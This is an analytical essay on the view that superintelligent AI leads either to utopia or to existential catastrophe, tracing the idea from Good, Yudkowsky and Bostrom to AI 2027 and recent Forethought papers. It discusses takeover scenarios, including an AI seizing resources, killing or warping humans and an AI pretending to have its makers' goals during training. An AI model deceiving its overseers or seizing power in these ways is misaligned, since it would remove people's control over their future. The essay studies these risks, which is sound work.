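# Utopia or catastrophe: the view that superintelligence leads to one extreme or the other

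## What the two-outcome view claims

The two-outcome view is that superintelligent AI will lead either to a near-ideal future or to an existential catastrophe, with little chance of a lasting mediocre or mixed future. People who hold this view can disagree about which outcome is more likely. An optimist who gives the near-ideal future a 95% chance and catastrophe 5% holds it, and so does a pessimist who reverses those numbers.

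In rough outline, *Charting the precipice*, an essay on how to rank threats to humanity's survival, considers only two cases. If people build aligned AI powerful enough to transform the world, it poses no threat itself, most likely deals with the other threats, and lets civilisation spread beyond Earth and become robust to later disasters. A very long and overwhelmingly valuable future follows. If people fail to get aligned AI, then unaligned AI or some other danger probably kills everyone or permanently damages humanity's chance of expanding beyond the solar system.

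Much practical advice depends on whether the two-outcome view is right. If it is, someone who wants the long-run future to go well need only raise the odds of the good outcome. Who controls AI, how people divide its proceeds and what rights digital minds should have would then matter only so far as they change those odds. If the view is wrong, these questions could matter as much as survival.

In this debate, a superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. This is a higher bar than matching a human expert or beating everyone at one task, as chess programs do. The definition doesn't specify what the system will use its ability for.

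Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers, or people generally, want. These can conflict. A system that serves a would-be dictator does what its maker wants but may be a disaster for everyone else. So unless "aligned" is defined to mean good for humanity, the claim that an aligned system would be good for humanity needs its own argument.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. Later writers have built on this definition, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in *Existential Risks* (2002), but people often forget its second half. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) lists cases in which humanity survives: a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves a small population permanently living at subsistence level, or an oppressive world regime that never falls. *Beyond Existential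 Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) adds a misaligned superintelligence that takes control of the future, makes almost nothing of value, and keeps some humans around as humans keep giant pandas.

Every possible future either contains an existential catastrophe or doesn't, so on a loose enough reading the two-outcome view can't be false. It is a substantive claim only if it means that futures with a catastrophe are near the bottom of the range of value and all others are near the top, and checking that requires a scale of value.

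### A scale for futures

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) provides a scale for the value of possible futures. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that works on the long-run consequences of AI. The paper gives extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. Multiplying by 100 makes the numbers easier to read. Extinction here means that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it. The best feasible future is at the 99.99th percentile, so humanity has only about a one in ten thousand chance of reaching a future at least that good. A near-best future, or "eutopia", scores at least 90.

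*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) uses gambles to define the numbers in between. Each future is compared with a gamble that yields the best feasible future with probability *p* and extinction otherwise. If having a future for certain seems exactly as good as the gamble when *p* is 30%, that future scores 30.

Anyone who scores a pleasant, prosperous, peaceful future at 30 on this scale must regard a coin flip between the best feasible future and extinction as the better prospect. This doesn't commit them to tossing the coin, and Moorhouse and MacAskill allow that it may be very wrong to take such risks on other people's behalf. The method also needs a moral view that can consistently rank any two prospects. Some reasonable views can't do this, and the scale has no meaning for them.

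A low score doesn't have to mean a bleak world, either. A participant in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against picturing a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value as barren or hollow. It might be radically better than the present, with real joy and freedom, and still score 0.001 out of 100 because the best feasible future is so much better. A future full of suffering can be worse than extinction, in which case it scores below zero.

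Nobody knows which future will happen, so a forecaster spreads probability along the scale, giving more to the likelier futures. This produces a probability distribution over the value of the future. The probabilities are degrees of belief, because we have no record of past superintelligences from which to count frequencies. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom describes the relevant kind of probability as the credence that an ideally reasonable observer would have given the evidence now available.

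A coin-flip forecast puts half the probability at exactly 0 and half at exactly 100, while an even forecast spreads it uniformly from 0 to 100.

| Forecast | Average value | Chance below 10 | Chance from 10 to 90 | Chance above 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flip | 50 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Even | 50 | 10% | 80% | 10% |

The forecasts have the same average but agree on almost nothing else. The coin-flip forecast is an extreme case of a bimodal distribution, which has two separate peaks and little between them. The peaks can differ in height, as they do in the 95-to-5 optimist's forecast. Under the even forecast, the future is by far most likely to be neither close to worthless nor close to the best.

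The shape of the forecast also affects which actions are worth taking. Suppose a reform would add five points to any future that would otherwise score between 40 and 60. The even forecast puts a fifth of the probability in that band, so the reform raises the average score by one point, as much as moving one percentage point of probability from extinction to the best feasible future. Under the coin-flip forecast, the reform has no effect because no future falls in that band.

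### Three claims that travel together

Arguments about the two-outcome view tend to run together three claims:

1. High stakes: the gap in value between extinction and the best feasible future is enormous.
2. An empty middle: little probability lies between the two ends.
3. No way into the middle: whatever people do, they can only move probability from one end to the other.

The case for high stakes is mostly arithmetic. Bostrom supposes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. That allows at least 10^16 (ten thousand trillion) human lives of normal length, not counting people who might live elsewhere or minds that might run on computers. If each life has value and the values add up, then cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. One can object to the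 assumption that the values add up.

High stakes do not make intermediate outcomes unlikely. Suppose Bostrom's 10^16 lives sit at 100 on the scale, value grows in proportion to the number of lives, and the even forecast applies. Each point is then worth a hundred trillion lives, and 80% of the probability still lies between 10 and 90. If anything, high stakes make the middle matter more, since a slip from 70 to 69 means losing the equivalent of a hundred trillion lives. *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (Beckstead, 2013) argues that Bostrom's reasoning supports the conclusion that humanity's long-term potential is extremely important. But it finds no strong evidence in that reasoning that reducing existential risk is the best way to protect this potential, because a much broader class of actions may affect it.

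Intermediate outcomes can be unlikely even if people could bring one about, because a forecast already includes a guess about what people will do. Suppose the coin-flip forecast is right today, partly because nobody expects governments to sign a certain treaty. The treaty would permanently give 30% of all the resources civilisation will ever have to a group that would make nothing of value with them. It would not change the chance of extinction. If value is proportional to well-used resources, signing it would turn every future that would have scored 100 into an intermediate one that scores 70.

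MacAskill and Assadi have a formula that separates the two kinds of effect. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if one does nothing in particular, and *K* the average value of the future given that humanity avoids it. Let *P′* and *K′* be the same quantities after some action. Counting catastrophe as zero, the action changes expected value by

(*P′* − *P*) × *K* + *P′* × (*K′* − *K*)

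They call the left-hand term the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the odds of catastrophe. The right-hand term is its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe occurs. For the treaty, *P* and *P′* are both 0.5, *K* is 100 and *K′* is 70. The existential impact is zero, and the trajectory impact is 0.5 × (−30), a loss of 15 points. Someone who considered only the odds of catastrophe would have no reason to object to the treaty. The two-outcome view implies that no option like this treaty is really available, because it holds that intermediate outcomes can't be reached.

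(The implication fails in the other direction too. If a fifth of the probability sat in the middle and no one could do anything to shift it, people could still only move probability between the ends, and the middle would be far from empty.)

### Dichotomy

In January 2026, MacAskill and Assadi set out a thesis they call Dichotomy, which concerns how much difference intelligent life of human origin makes to the value of the universe. According to Dichotomy, the distribution of that difference across possible futures is "very strongly bimodal, no matter what actions we take". On this view, a significant share of the probability clusters at low or near-zero value and another significant share at high positive value, with little in between, and no action can move an outcome outside these clusters.

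In the definition, "human origin" includes the AI systems that people build, so a machine civilisation that replaced humanity would still count, whether it was good or bad. Happy aliens in a distant galaxy don't count, because humanity made no difference to them. Both clusters need a significant share of the probability, so someone certain of doom does not believe in Dichotomy, even though they also rule out middling outcomes. The definition is general, and the two-outcome view applies the same idea to a world with superintelligence. MacAskill and Assadi don't quantify "very strongly", so there is some room to argue about borderline distributions.

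They wrote the definition to test Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that one should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and they reject Dichotomy after examining three arguments for it. Their first reason for doubt is a case in which somebody becomes dictator of a stable world regime that never ends. The value of the resulting society would seem to depend on what the dictator wants, and it could fall anywhere from the worst possible to the best. A defender of Dichotomy has to explain why the dictator's wishes would cluster at two points, and why nobody could influence them by some intermediate amount.

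A reader who replied to *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's short summary of the paper, thought it unfair to demand so strong a thesis, and guessed that Bostrom would not have supported it when writing about Maxipok. The reader found a weaker thesis more appealing, that most lasting mistakes are themselves existential catastrophes. It concerns lock-in, when civilisation enters a state that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. On this version, most lock-ins that predictably steer civilisation away from the best outcomes leave it with less than 10% of the value it could otherwise have had.

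The word "most" makes the weaker version much harder to refute. If governments could sign the treaty described above, that would be enough to refute Dichotomy as MacAskill and Assadi define it, because the treaty would bring outcomes to 70. The weaker version would still hold, with the treaty as an exception. (The reader concedes a similar exception, a universe split evenly between a civilisation that uses its share well and one that doesn't.) To refute the weaker version, a critic would have to show that such exceptions are common among the lock-ins people might actually face.

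Whether either version is true may also depend on how value is measured. For example, a happy society confined to one solar system can score near 100 if value levels off at modest scale, but near 0 if value keeps growing with every galaxy put to good use.

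## Where the view came from and how firmly its authors held it

The pairing of utopia with extinction goes back at least to 1959, when the British statistician I. J. Good described what would happen once people had a machine good enough to design a better one. Muehlhauser (2012) includes the passage in a timeline of early ideas about AI risk. Good expected an "explosion", after which machines would take over all the problems of science and technology and nobody would need to work. He thought the result would be either a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem.

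Good named two outcomes without arguing that they were the only ones. The same is true of much of the writing now cited for the two-outcome view, which describes at length how good and how bad things could get but seldom estimates the chance of anything in between. An author who mentions just the two extremes may believe only that the stakes are high.

### Friendly AI as a pass-fail test

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) was one of the first long treatments of how to make a superintelligence safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded its publisher, the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He used "Friendly AI" to mean AI that benefits people and doesn't harm them, even after it has far outgrown human abilities. In his view, success could have "arbitrarily large" good consequences, depending on how powerful the AI is, and failure could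 have equally unlimited bad ones. Both grow the further into the future one looks.

This is only a claim that the stakes are high. Yudkowsky distinguished "sufficiently Friendly" behaviour from "maximally Friendly" behaviour. A superintelligence friendly enough to keep everyone alive and well, but much less friendly than it could have been, might produce a middle outcome.

One idea in the same work does suggest that there would be no middling outcomes. Yudkowsky described a "truly perfect" Friendly AI that would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what the right thing was. If a later researcher found a better philosophy of Friendliness, the AI would redesign itself to match. Such an AI could turn a flawed start into a near-best future by correcting its makers' mistakes. But Yudkowsky was describing an ideal rather than making a forecast, and in the same passage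 he imagined perfect software that fits in 4K of memory and has a telepathic user interface.

Yudkowsky (2006) drew a sharper contrast between success and failure in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter drafted for a book published in 2008. He supposed that a superintelligence might quickly learn to build things atom by atom. A Friendly AI with that ability could solve any problem that can be solved by moving atoms or by creative thinking. An unfriendly one could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its own goal, which would be fatal for people unless the goal took account of them. He thought people underestimated both the good and bad effects of AI because the word "intelligence" made them think of Einstein rather than the gap between humans and other species.

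He also graded the possible results of AI research. In his view, failing to build AI is acceptable, and so is building Friendly AI, but building AI and failing to make it Friendly is unacceptable. He gave no grade for an AI that is partly Friendly.

The view was partly a forecast and partly an engineering precaution. Yudkowsky had three reasons for assuming that AI could make very large jumps in intelligence. The assumption was the cautious one, it discouraged people from building AI they didn't understand, and he thought such jumps were probable. The first two are reasons to plan for large jumps even without predicting them. The third is a prediction, but Yudkowsky admitted that he had no confirmed theory from which to calculate the odds, and he declined to give narrow confidence intervals.

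He also had a plan for a world without sharp jumps, where people could try to make most AIs Friendly, provided the rest could do damage but not global damage. A world with both good and bad AIs isn't obviously a utopia or a catastrophe.

Some of the examples from these years fit the two-outcome view badly. In the chapter, Yudkowsky imagined programmers who build an AI to impose communism, libertarianism or another favourite political system because they expect that system to bring utopia. He called this a philosophical failure, as distinct from a technical failure, in which the code does something the programmers never intended. His example of a technical failure was an AI that learns to value smiling faces and fills the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of them.

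The galaxy of smiley faces is clearly a catastrophe. But an AI that does exactly what its makers asked, and permanently enforces a mistaken political system, might leave billions of people alive and many of them fairly happy. Yudkowsky didn't estimate how good that world would be. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) gave a darker example of the same kind, warning that an AI with the explicit moral values of the year 1800 "might now be fighting to reestablish slavery".

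A defender of the two-outcome view can reply that a world locked into slavery is an existential catastrophe. That seems right, but it is less clear that a society that gets one smaller thing wrong forever would also count as one. These authors didn't need to settle this because they used the examples to argue that AI should learn and revise its values instead of following a fixed list.

The 2010 paper also set out the Singularity Institute's general position. Yudkowsky and colleagues wanted to make the consequences of an intelligence explosion "good rather than bad". They did not see it as their job to predict which they would be, and gave no probabilities. They pointed out that intervening would be pointless if the outcome were already fixed. They thought a broad range of AI designs might look safe at first and later cause human extinction, but that well-designed AI could bring "similarly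 enormous benefits", such as an end to diseases and protection from nuclear risks.

In 2013 Yudkowsky came much closer to stating the two-outcome view outright. In an online discussion of Beckstead's essay on astronomical waste, he described his model of the future as "just a pass-fail test". In his model, humanity passes if someone builds a stable, self-improving AI that works out what people would want and pursues it, before something like an unfriendly AI or a war with nanotechnological weapons makes that permanently impossible.

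Beckstead agreed that some possibilities have sharp thresholds like this. But he thought other scenarios were also plausible, including worlds organised around decentralised markets or democracies, where gradual improvements might matter a great deal. Neither of them gave a probability for those worlds, so the exchange did little to resolve their disagreement.

### Bostrom's condition

Bostrom was more guarded. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he described a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips, and which turns the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. He also worried about less dramatic failures. The makers might build the superintelligence to serve only a select group, or it might create a world that looks desirable to people today but turns out to be a false utopia, in which things essential to human flourishing are permanently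 lost.

A false utopia counts as an existential catastrophe if the loss is drastic enough. A superintelligence that serves a select group is harder to classify, because the outcome depends largely on what the group wants and how it treats everyone else.

The same paper contains the beginnings of an argument that little or nothing lies between the two extremes. Bostrom suggested that if the benefits of superintelligence are vast enough, people needn't haggle much over the exact shares, since even a tiny share could guarantee a very long and very good life. If so, a future with an unfair division of the benefits could still be close to the best. This argument works only if extra resources add little value once everyone is well off. Someone who thinks that twice the resources could support twice as many good lives will care a lot about who gets them.

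MacAskill and Assadi based their definition of Dichotomy on an email that Bostrom wrote to Beckstead in 2013. In the passage that *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes, Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk works best if the likely futures "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", the very good and the very bad. He wrote that the concept is less useful if there are many scenarios, all about equally plausible, that vary continuously in how good they are.

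This is a condition rather than a finding. Before marking any exams, a teacher can think that pass and fail are good enough grades if most students do either very well or very badly.

Bostrom then gave two reasons why the condition might hold. The first is that extinction is "quite dichotomous", since it either happens or doesn't. The second is that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best path over time. MacAskill and Assadi treat these remarks as a defence of Dichotomy, and the remarks do contain one. But Bostrom endorsed the second reason only weakly, introducing it with "there is also a thought", and Dichotomy, with its "no matter what actions we take", is a much stronger claim than any he made in the email.

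In the same email he raised one of the main objections to the view. He wrote that a more careful analysis would have to consider things such as global values and coordination. In some scenarios these may vary more or less continuously, and the value of the long-term outcome may vary with them. He added that how much these complications matter depends partly on unsettled questions about what is valuable. He also reminded Beckstead that getting permanently stuck in a "radically suboptimal state" already counts as an existential catastrophe, so some outcomes that seem intermediate are catastrophes by definition.

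Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared the next year. In the preface he warned that humanity would probably get only one chance, because an unfriendly superintelligence would stop people from replacing it or changing its preferences, and their fate would be sealed. Brundage's (2015) review of the book, *Taking superintelligence seriously*, describes its central argument as being that the default outcome is likely to be catastrophic.

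These passages sound like the two-outcome view, but an earlier one does not. After reviewing what experts expected, Bostrom thought it might be reasonable to believe that "a wide range of outcomes may have a significant chance of occurring". The range included extremely good outcomes and outcomes as bad as human extinction, but he didn't limit it to those. The sentence is weak evidence of his own forecast, since he was summing up expert opinion.

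The passages are consistent with each other. The argument for catastrophe concerns what a superintelligence would do if nobody had taken great care over its goals, and it is strongest if a single project pulls so far ahead that it can impose its goals on the world. Bostrom took that possibility seriously but didn't treat it as certain. He gave another chapter to worlds with many competing superintelligent agents, in which humans might live on as something like pensioners. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brundage quotes, saw no plausible way for one project to increase its intelligence vastly faster than the rest of the world. If Hanson is right, one AI is much less likely to decide everything, and the case for two outcomes is weaker.

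Bostrom also proposed a "common good principle", on which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. If every future with a well-controlled superintelligence were near the best, it would hardly matter whom the developers meant to benefit. (The principle could still be useful for calming a race between rival projects, so it doesn't prove that Bostrom expected middle outcomes.)

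Brundage described Bostrom's book as "highly tentative and caveated" in important respects and thought this appropriate for such a young field. Bostrom wrote in the preface that he expected to have made many mistakes. According to Brundage, press coverage was already full of mischaracterisations of Bostrom's ideas.

### Popular accounts

The best-known popular version of the two-outcome view is a two-part essay that Tim Urban published on his blog *Wait But Why* in January 2015. The second part is titled *The AI Revolution: Our Immortality or Extinction*. Drawing on Bostrom, Urban pictured each species wobbling along a balance beam, with extinction on one side and immortality on the other. Species eventually fall off on the extinction side, and none has reached immortality. Urban thought superintelligence would make immortality possible for the first time, and that its impact would probably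 knock humanity off the beam in one direction or the other.

Urban's picture of a beam has no middle outcome, because anyone who falls off must land on one side or the other. But immortality is an odd choice for the good side, since a species could last forever under a cruel dictator or in comfortable mediocrity. Even if Urban is right that superintelligence will knock humanity off the beam, the immortal side covers nearly the whole scale of value, including everything between 10 and 90.

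The physicist Stephen Hawking's public remarks became more absolute. In a 2014 newspaper article with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, he wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and might also be the last unless people learned to avoid the risks. At the opening of a research centre in Cambridge in October 2016, he predicted that powerful AI would be "either the best, or the worst thing, ever to happen to humanity", but said that nobody yet knew which.

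Taken literally, even Hawking's later remark leaves room for a middle outcome. The best thing ever to happen to humanity only has to be better than everything that has happened so far, and a future that scores 30 out of 100 could easily be that. Paradise is a much higher standard, though most of Hawking's listeners probably thought he meant a choice between paradise and ruin.

### Endings and forecasts since 2025

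In April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario with two endings. In the "race" ending, the leading American AI company continues despite signs that its AI is misaligned, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company goes back to a system whose reasoning people can read and builds an aligned superintelligence from there. Most people become very rich, and civilisation starts to spread into space.

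The good ending of this story fits the two-outcome view less neatly than it seems to, because it leaves a small committee of officials and company leaders in control of the superintelligence. The authors said clearly that they weren't recommending this path. They wrote it as a guess at how humanity might muddle through with luck and with decent people winning the power struggles. If the committee had used its position to enrich its members and silence everyone else, the scenario would have needed a third ending. Writing only two endings also doesn't commit an author to thinking that others are improbable.

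Two months later Mark Wynne and Lillian Derr, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, charted American output per person since 1870 and sketched several paths to 2050. On one path AI ends scarcity and output shoots upwards, and on another AI causes human extinction and output falls to zero. Between them, output stays close to its historical trend. Wynne and Derr saw little empirical evidence for giving much weight to either extreme. They thought it more reasonable to suppose that AI would raise annual productivity growth by 0.3 percentage points for a decade, which would make output per person in 2050 only a few thousand dollars higher.

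The chart shows that many economists expect something in between, but it isn't strong evidence against the two-outcome view. That view is about what happens if people build superintelligence, and the near-trend path may describe a world where they haven't built it by 2050. Output per person is also a poor measure of how good a future is, because a permanent dictatorship could follow the upward line as easily as a free society.

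In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods and current understanding, everyone on Earth will die, and they called for an international halt. In 2010, by contrast, Yudkowsky and his co-authors had declined to predict whether things would go well or badly.

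The book's main claim also differs from the two-outcome view. It gives one outcome for superintelligence built with today's methods, and the hopeful alternative is not to build it. Someone could accept this and still think that a later superintelligence, built with much better understanding, might lead to a middling future. Readers who cite the book as evidence that AI will bring either utopia or doom are adding a utopia that its main claim doesn't include.

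In January 2026, MacAskill and Assadi wrote in *Beyond Existential Risk* that views of this kind are "commonly held" among people who think reducing existential risk is the way to improve the long-term future. They were reporting their own experience rather than a survey, so it is hard to tell how common the view is or how strictly people hold it.

Bostrom published a paper the same year on when to launch superintelligence, in which he weighed the chance of doom against the prospect of much longer lives. Defending it against critics, he wrote that there can be value in working out "what follows from various possible theoretical positions". He said that several of his earlier papers, including the ones that introduced existential risk and Maxipok, mostly worked out what follows from an impersonal perspective. He was describing the papers' moral assumptions, not their forecasts, but he took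 a similar approach in the 2013 email. There he explained what would follow if the likely scenarios fell into two categories, but did not assert that they do.

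## Why a superintelligence might push outcomes to the extremes

The technical argument that superintelligence would sort futures into two groups has four premises:

1. Decisive power: one AI system, or a group acting as one, becomes able to settle the future whatever anyone else does.
2. Fragile value: a system with that much power and slightly wrong goals produces a nearly worthless future.
3. Nothing left: an AI that doesn't share human goals leaves people nothing.
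4. Full repair: an aligned superintelligence removes the other dangers and solves the problems that remain.

If all four claims are true, a misaligned superintelligence leads to the bottom of the scale and an aligned one leads to the top. But someone can accept only two or three of them, and each false claim would allow a different kind of middle outcome.

### Decisive power

The usual argument that superintelligence would bring decisive power is based on the "explosion" that Good expected, in which machines design better machines. If the explosion is fast enough, whoever starts it first becomes more capable than everyone else combined before anyone can react.

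In the discussion of Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), one participant argued that the physical limits on intelligence must be far above anything humanity has now. The mathematician John von Neumann's brain ran on about 20 watts, and electricity for a million such minds would cost something like $1,000 an hour. The participant found this convincing, but wanted a better argument for the last step, from a self-improving AI to a single agent that outpaces the rest of the world.

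Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objected that this picture attributes the achievements of societies to individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might spend all day getting a pot of water, while an average American today can easily get drinks from across the oceans. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann's help. An AI somewhat smarter than any person would therefore be unlikely to invent better weapons than a whole society can. Grace thought it would more likely do paid work, with the money going to its owners.

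This is a good objection to the idea that a lone system slightly above human level could take over, but it is weaker against superintelligence. Anyone who can run one copy of a system can probably run a great many, and a million copies working together are a society. Grace also granted that AI systems will probably be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. She concluded only that systems of roughly human ability wouldn't destroy the world immediately or gain power as easily as people imagine.

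Gradual progress would give rivals time to catch up. Another participant in the discussion of Soares's post expected AI to take slightly more than three years to go from doing 20% of AI research to doing all of it. AI might then take about six months to approach the limits of what minds on ordinary supercomputers can do, though the participant didn't take the six-month figure very seriously. This timeline is much slower than Yudkowsky expected, and it would allow several groups to compete.

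The same participant thought that competing AIs would still very likely coordinate to push humans aside. Colonial powers fought each other constantly, but this didn't save the people they colonised. Someone else pointed out that coordination is hard for game-theoretic reasons, and saw no clear reason why AIs would find it easier to work with each other than with people.

Even if the colonial comparison is right, it doesn't imply only two outcomes, because the rivals may want different things. Suppose ten equally powerful systems divide all resources equally. Each has a 50% chance of using its share well, and a badly used share is worth nothing. If value is proportional to well-used resources and the ten chances are independent, the future achieves between 10% and 90% of its maximum value in all but 2 of every 1,024 cases. If a single system with the same 50% chance controlled all the resources,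 the result would always be either 0% or 100%.

The ten systems are as good as one only if they succeed or fail together. They might, since their makers may use similar methods and make the same mistakes, or the ruthless systems may destroy the others. So the number of systems matters less than how often they share their faults. (People might also lose influence bit by bit without any system seizing power, which is another way to reach a middling world.)

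### Fragile value

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) is the best-known argument that a superintelligence with almost the right values can be as bad as one with entirely wrong values. He claimed that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless the goal system shaping it inherits human morals reliably and in detail.

His main example is boredom. A mind with almost all human values, but no desire for variety, might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. Another mind might value the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend, without caring whether it had done either. A third might make real discoveries, but with nobody conscious to enjoy them.

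Yudkowsky thought that more than one omission would be fatal, though not every one. He also argued that an intelligent mind need not dislike repetition. A mind with a fixed goal has reason to explore until it finds a good option, and then to use that option again and again. He saw the human taste for novelty for its own sake as a quirk of evolution. The essay is more a statement of his position than a proof, since he said that a proper defence would draw on about 75% of his earlier blog posts.

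A small example shows how one omission can do so much damage. An AI controls 100 units of resources, which it can spend on comfort or on novelty. People value both, and neither is worth anything to them without the other. If *c* units go to comfort and *n* to novelty, the future scores

2 × √(*c* × *n*)

This reaches 100 when the split is even. But the AI's makers forgot about novelty, and its only goal is to make *c* as large as possible. At the start, comfort and novelty get 10 units each and the other 80 are unused.

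| Stage | Comfort (the AI's goal) | Novelty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| AI has used all the idle resources | 90 | 10 | 60 |
| AI has taken most of novelty's share | 99 | 1 | 20 |
| AI has taken everything | 100 | 0 | 0 |

While idle resources remain, the AI makes things better and the score triples. Anyone inspecting its work then would be pleased. Once the idle resources run out, it can increase comfort only by taking resources from novelty, and an AI with enough power takes them all. It has nothing against novelty, and its goal hasn't changed.

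The collapse depends on two assumptions. One is that comfort has no value without novelty. If the two instead contribute separately, with diminishing returns, so that value is proportional to √*c* + √*n*, the same AI still ignores novelty and spends everything on comfort, but the future scores 71, which is a middle outcome.

The other assumption is that novelty and comfort compete for resources. Someone in a discussion of the online post *On the fragility of values* pointed out that things nobody aims at can still turn up in large quantities. For example, the modern world makes a lot of carbon dioxide, though nobody is trying to maximise it. The post argues that an AI pursuing human values plus some unrelated goal could still run a good world if satisfying human values takes few enough resources. On this view, the fragile part is spelling human values out fully, after which they are fairly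 robust.

Grace thought that leaving out a value altogether was the wrong kind of error to worry about. A person who writes down human values from memory may forget boredom, just as a child who draws a face from memory may forget the nose. An AI trained on many examples makes smaller errors, so AI-generated faces almost always have noses.

The worked example supports Grace's view. Suppose the AI has learned to value both goods but gives comfort 60% of the weight, so that it maximises *c*^0.6 × *n*^0.4. It then splits the resources 60 to 40, and the future scores 98. If it gives comfort 90% of the weight, the future still scores 60. The score falls close to zero only if the AI gives novelty almost no weight.

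She also argued that people's values would probably still differ somewhat after any amount of reflection, so an AI whose values fell within the human range would, on average, be no worse in charge than some other person.

The analogy with faces is weaker than it seems, however, because an image generator produces typical faces, whereas a superintelligence might search for the best possible future by its own standards. A search for the image that a face detector rates most highly can easily end in something that looks nothing like a face. Training examples come from ordinary situations, and two goals can lead to the same choices in all of those but wildly different choices among the strange futures that only a superintelligence could build. Grace also saw a danger that training might produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the goals its makers want, in which case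 its real goals could be almost anything.

The harder an AI searches for ways to reach its goal, the more this applies. Grace described "weak pseudo-agents", which make some result more likely without looking for new routes to it or trying to become more consistent. Such a system might make Walmart more profitable by planning and forecasting much as a manager would, but it wouldn't invent nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains. She thought buyers would have some reason to prefer these systems, because a true maximiser is dangerous to its owner too.

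Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, a review that shares its title with Bostrom's book, made a related complaint. Ben Goertzel, who builds AI systems himself, wrote that Bostrom and Yudkowsky treat intelligent systems as reward-maximisers and then mistake the dangers of that design for dangers of AI in general. He preferred to think of intelligence as open-ended, developing in close contact with a changing environment. He also complained that arguments showing that disaster is possible often appear as if they showed that it is likely. (He wasn't doubting that AI would become powerful. He expected the step from human-level AI to a transformed world to take much less than 16 years.)

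Goertzel is right to distinguish what is possible from what is likely. The boredom example shows that one missing value could ruin the future, but not how often training would leave a value out. His alternative, an open-ended intelligence, is less reassuring because it could drift away from human values as easily as towards them.

### Nothing left for people

A future that is nearly worthless overall might still have some people in it. In his 2023 post, Soares explained why an AI that was completely indifferent to people would kill them instead of leaving them alone and mining asteroids.

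The AI could use the energy in living things as well as the sun's. If it encloses the sun to capture its light, the Earth freezes. People who have built one superintelligence might build another, which could rival the first. People also couldn't count on being useful to the AI. The horse population fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and the horses that remain are there because some people like them.

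An AI that liked having people around wouldn't kill them. But Soares thought that getting an AI to care about people even a little, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that the chance of billions of deaths in an AI takeover was more like 50% than 99%. He guessed that killing everyone would increase the AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth, and that keeping the Earth habitable might slow it down by about a month. If so, even a very faint preference for human survival would be enough for the AI to spare people. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano thought most societies would spend far more than that to protect the environment or avoid killing people they mostly don't care about.

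Christiano still saw many ways people could die. AIs at war with each other might seize resources from humans, because being a few days faster could decide who wins. A weak AI might kill many people while taking over. Some AIs might have particular preferences that leave no room for people, such as a preference for turning the Earth into a giant data centre. He considered each of these more likely than death through indifference alone.

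Soares answered that he had only meant to explain what follows if an AI is completely indifferent. They also disagreed about what to expect. Soares thought that a single AI would probably gain a decisive advantage quickly, so he didn't expect long fights over resources. He found it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans. But it might then replace humans with a version it liked better, which he counted as killing them. Similarly, people who preserve a wilderness might redesign it to remove the suffering of wild animals.

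In another discussion, Christiano pointed out that humans care slightly about whether weaker creatures get what they want. Humans are the only example we have of a highly intelligent species, so he found it odd to be confident that AIs would care a million times less. Soares replied that there are many ways to care about the wishes of weaker beings, and that most of them wouldn't leave people alive and well. For instance, an AI might grant every wish and let people ruin themselves. The exchange moved Soares somewhat towards the view that a misaligned AI would keep people around and warp them instead of killing them.

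Others in the discussion of the 2023 post were also unsure. One participant first estimated a 50% chance that a misaligned takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and later lowered it to perhaps 20%.

Suppose Christiano's hope comes true and people keep a trillionth of all resources. Soares said that this doesn't much matter compared with what humanity would lose. If value is proportional to resources, Soares is right, because that future scores one ten-billionth of a point out of 100. To reach even 10 points, people would have to keep a tenth of all resources, which is far more than Christiano was predicting.

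But the share that people keep might include the Earth. The 10^16 lives in Bostrom's calculation were all on Earth, so all of them could still be lived. To someone who thinks that value levels off at around that many lives, a spared Earth could be a middle outcome or even a good one. Christiano and Soares could agree completely about what the AI would do and still place the result at opposite ends of the scale.

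### Full repair

The good scenario in *Charting the precipice* relies on this premise. An AI that could cure any disease, find anyone building a biological weapon and keep the peace between governments would leave far fewer ways for things to go wrong.

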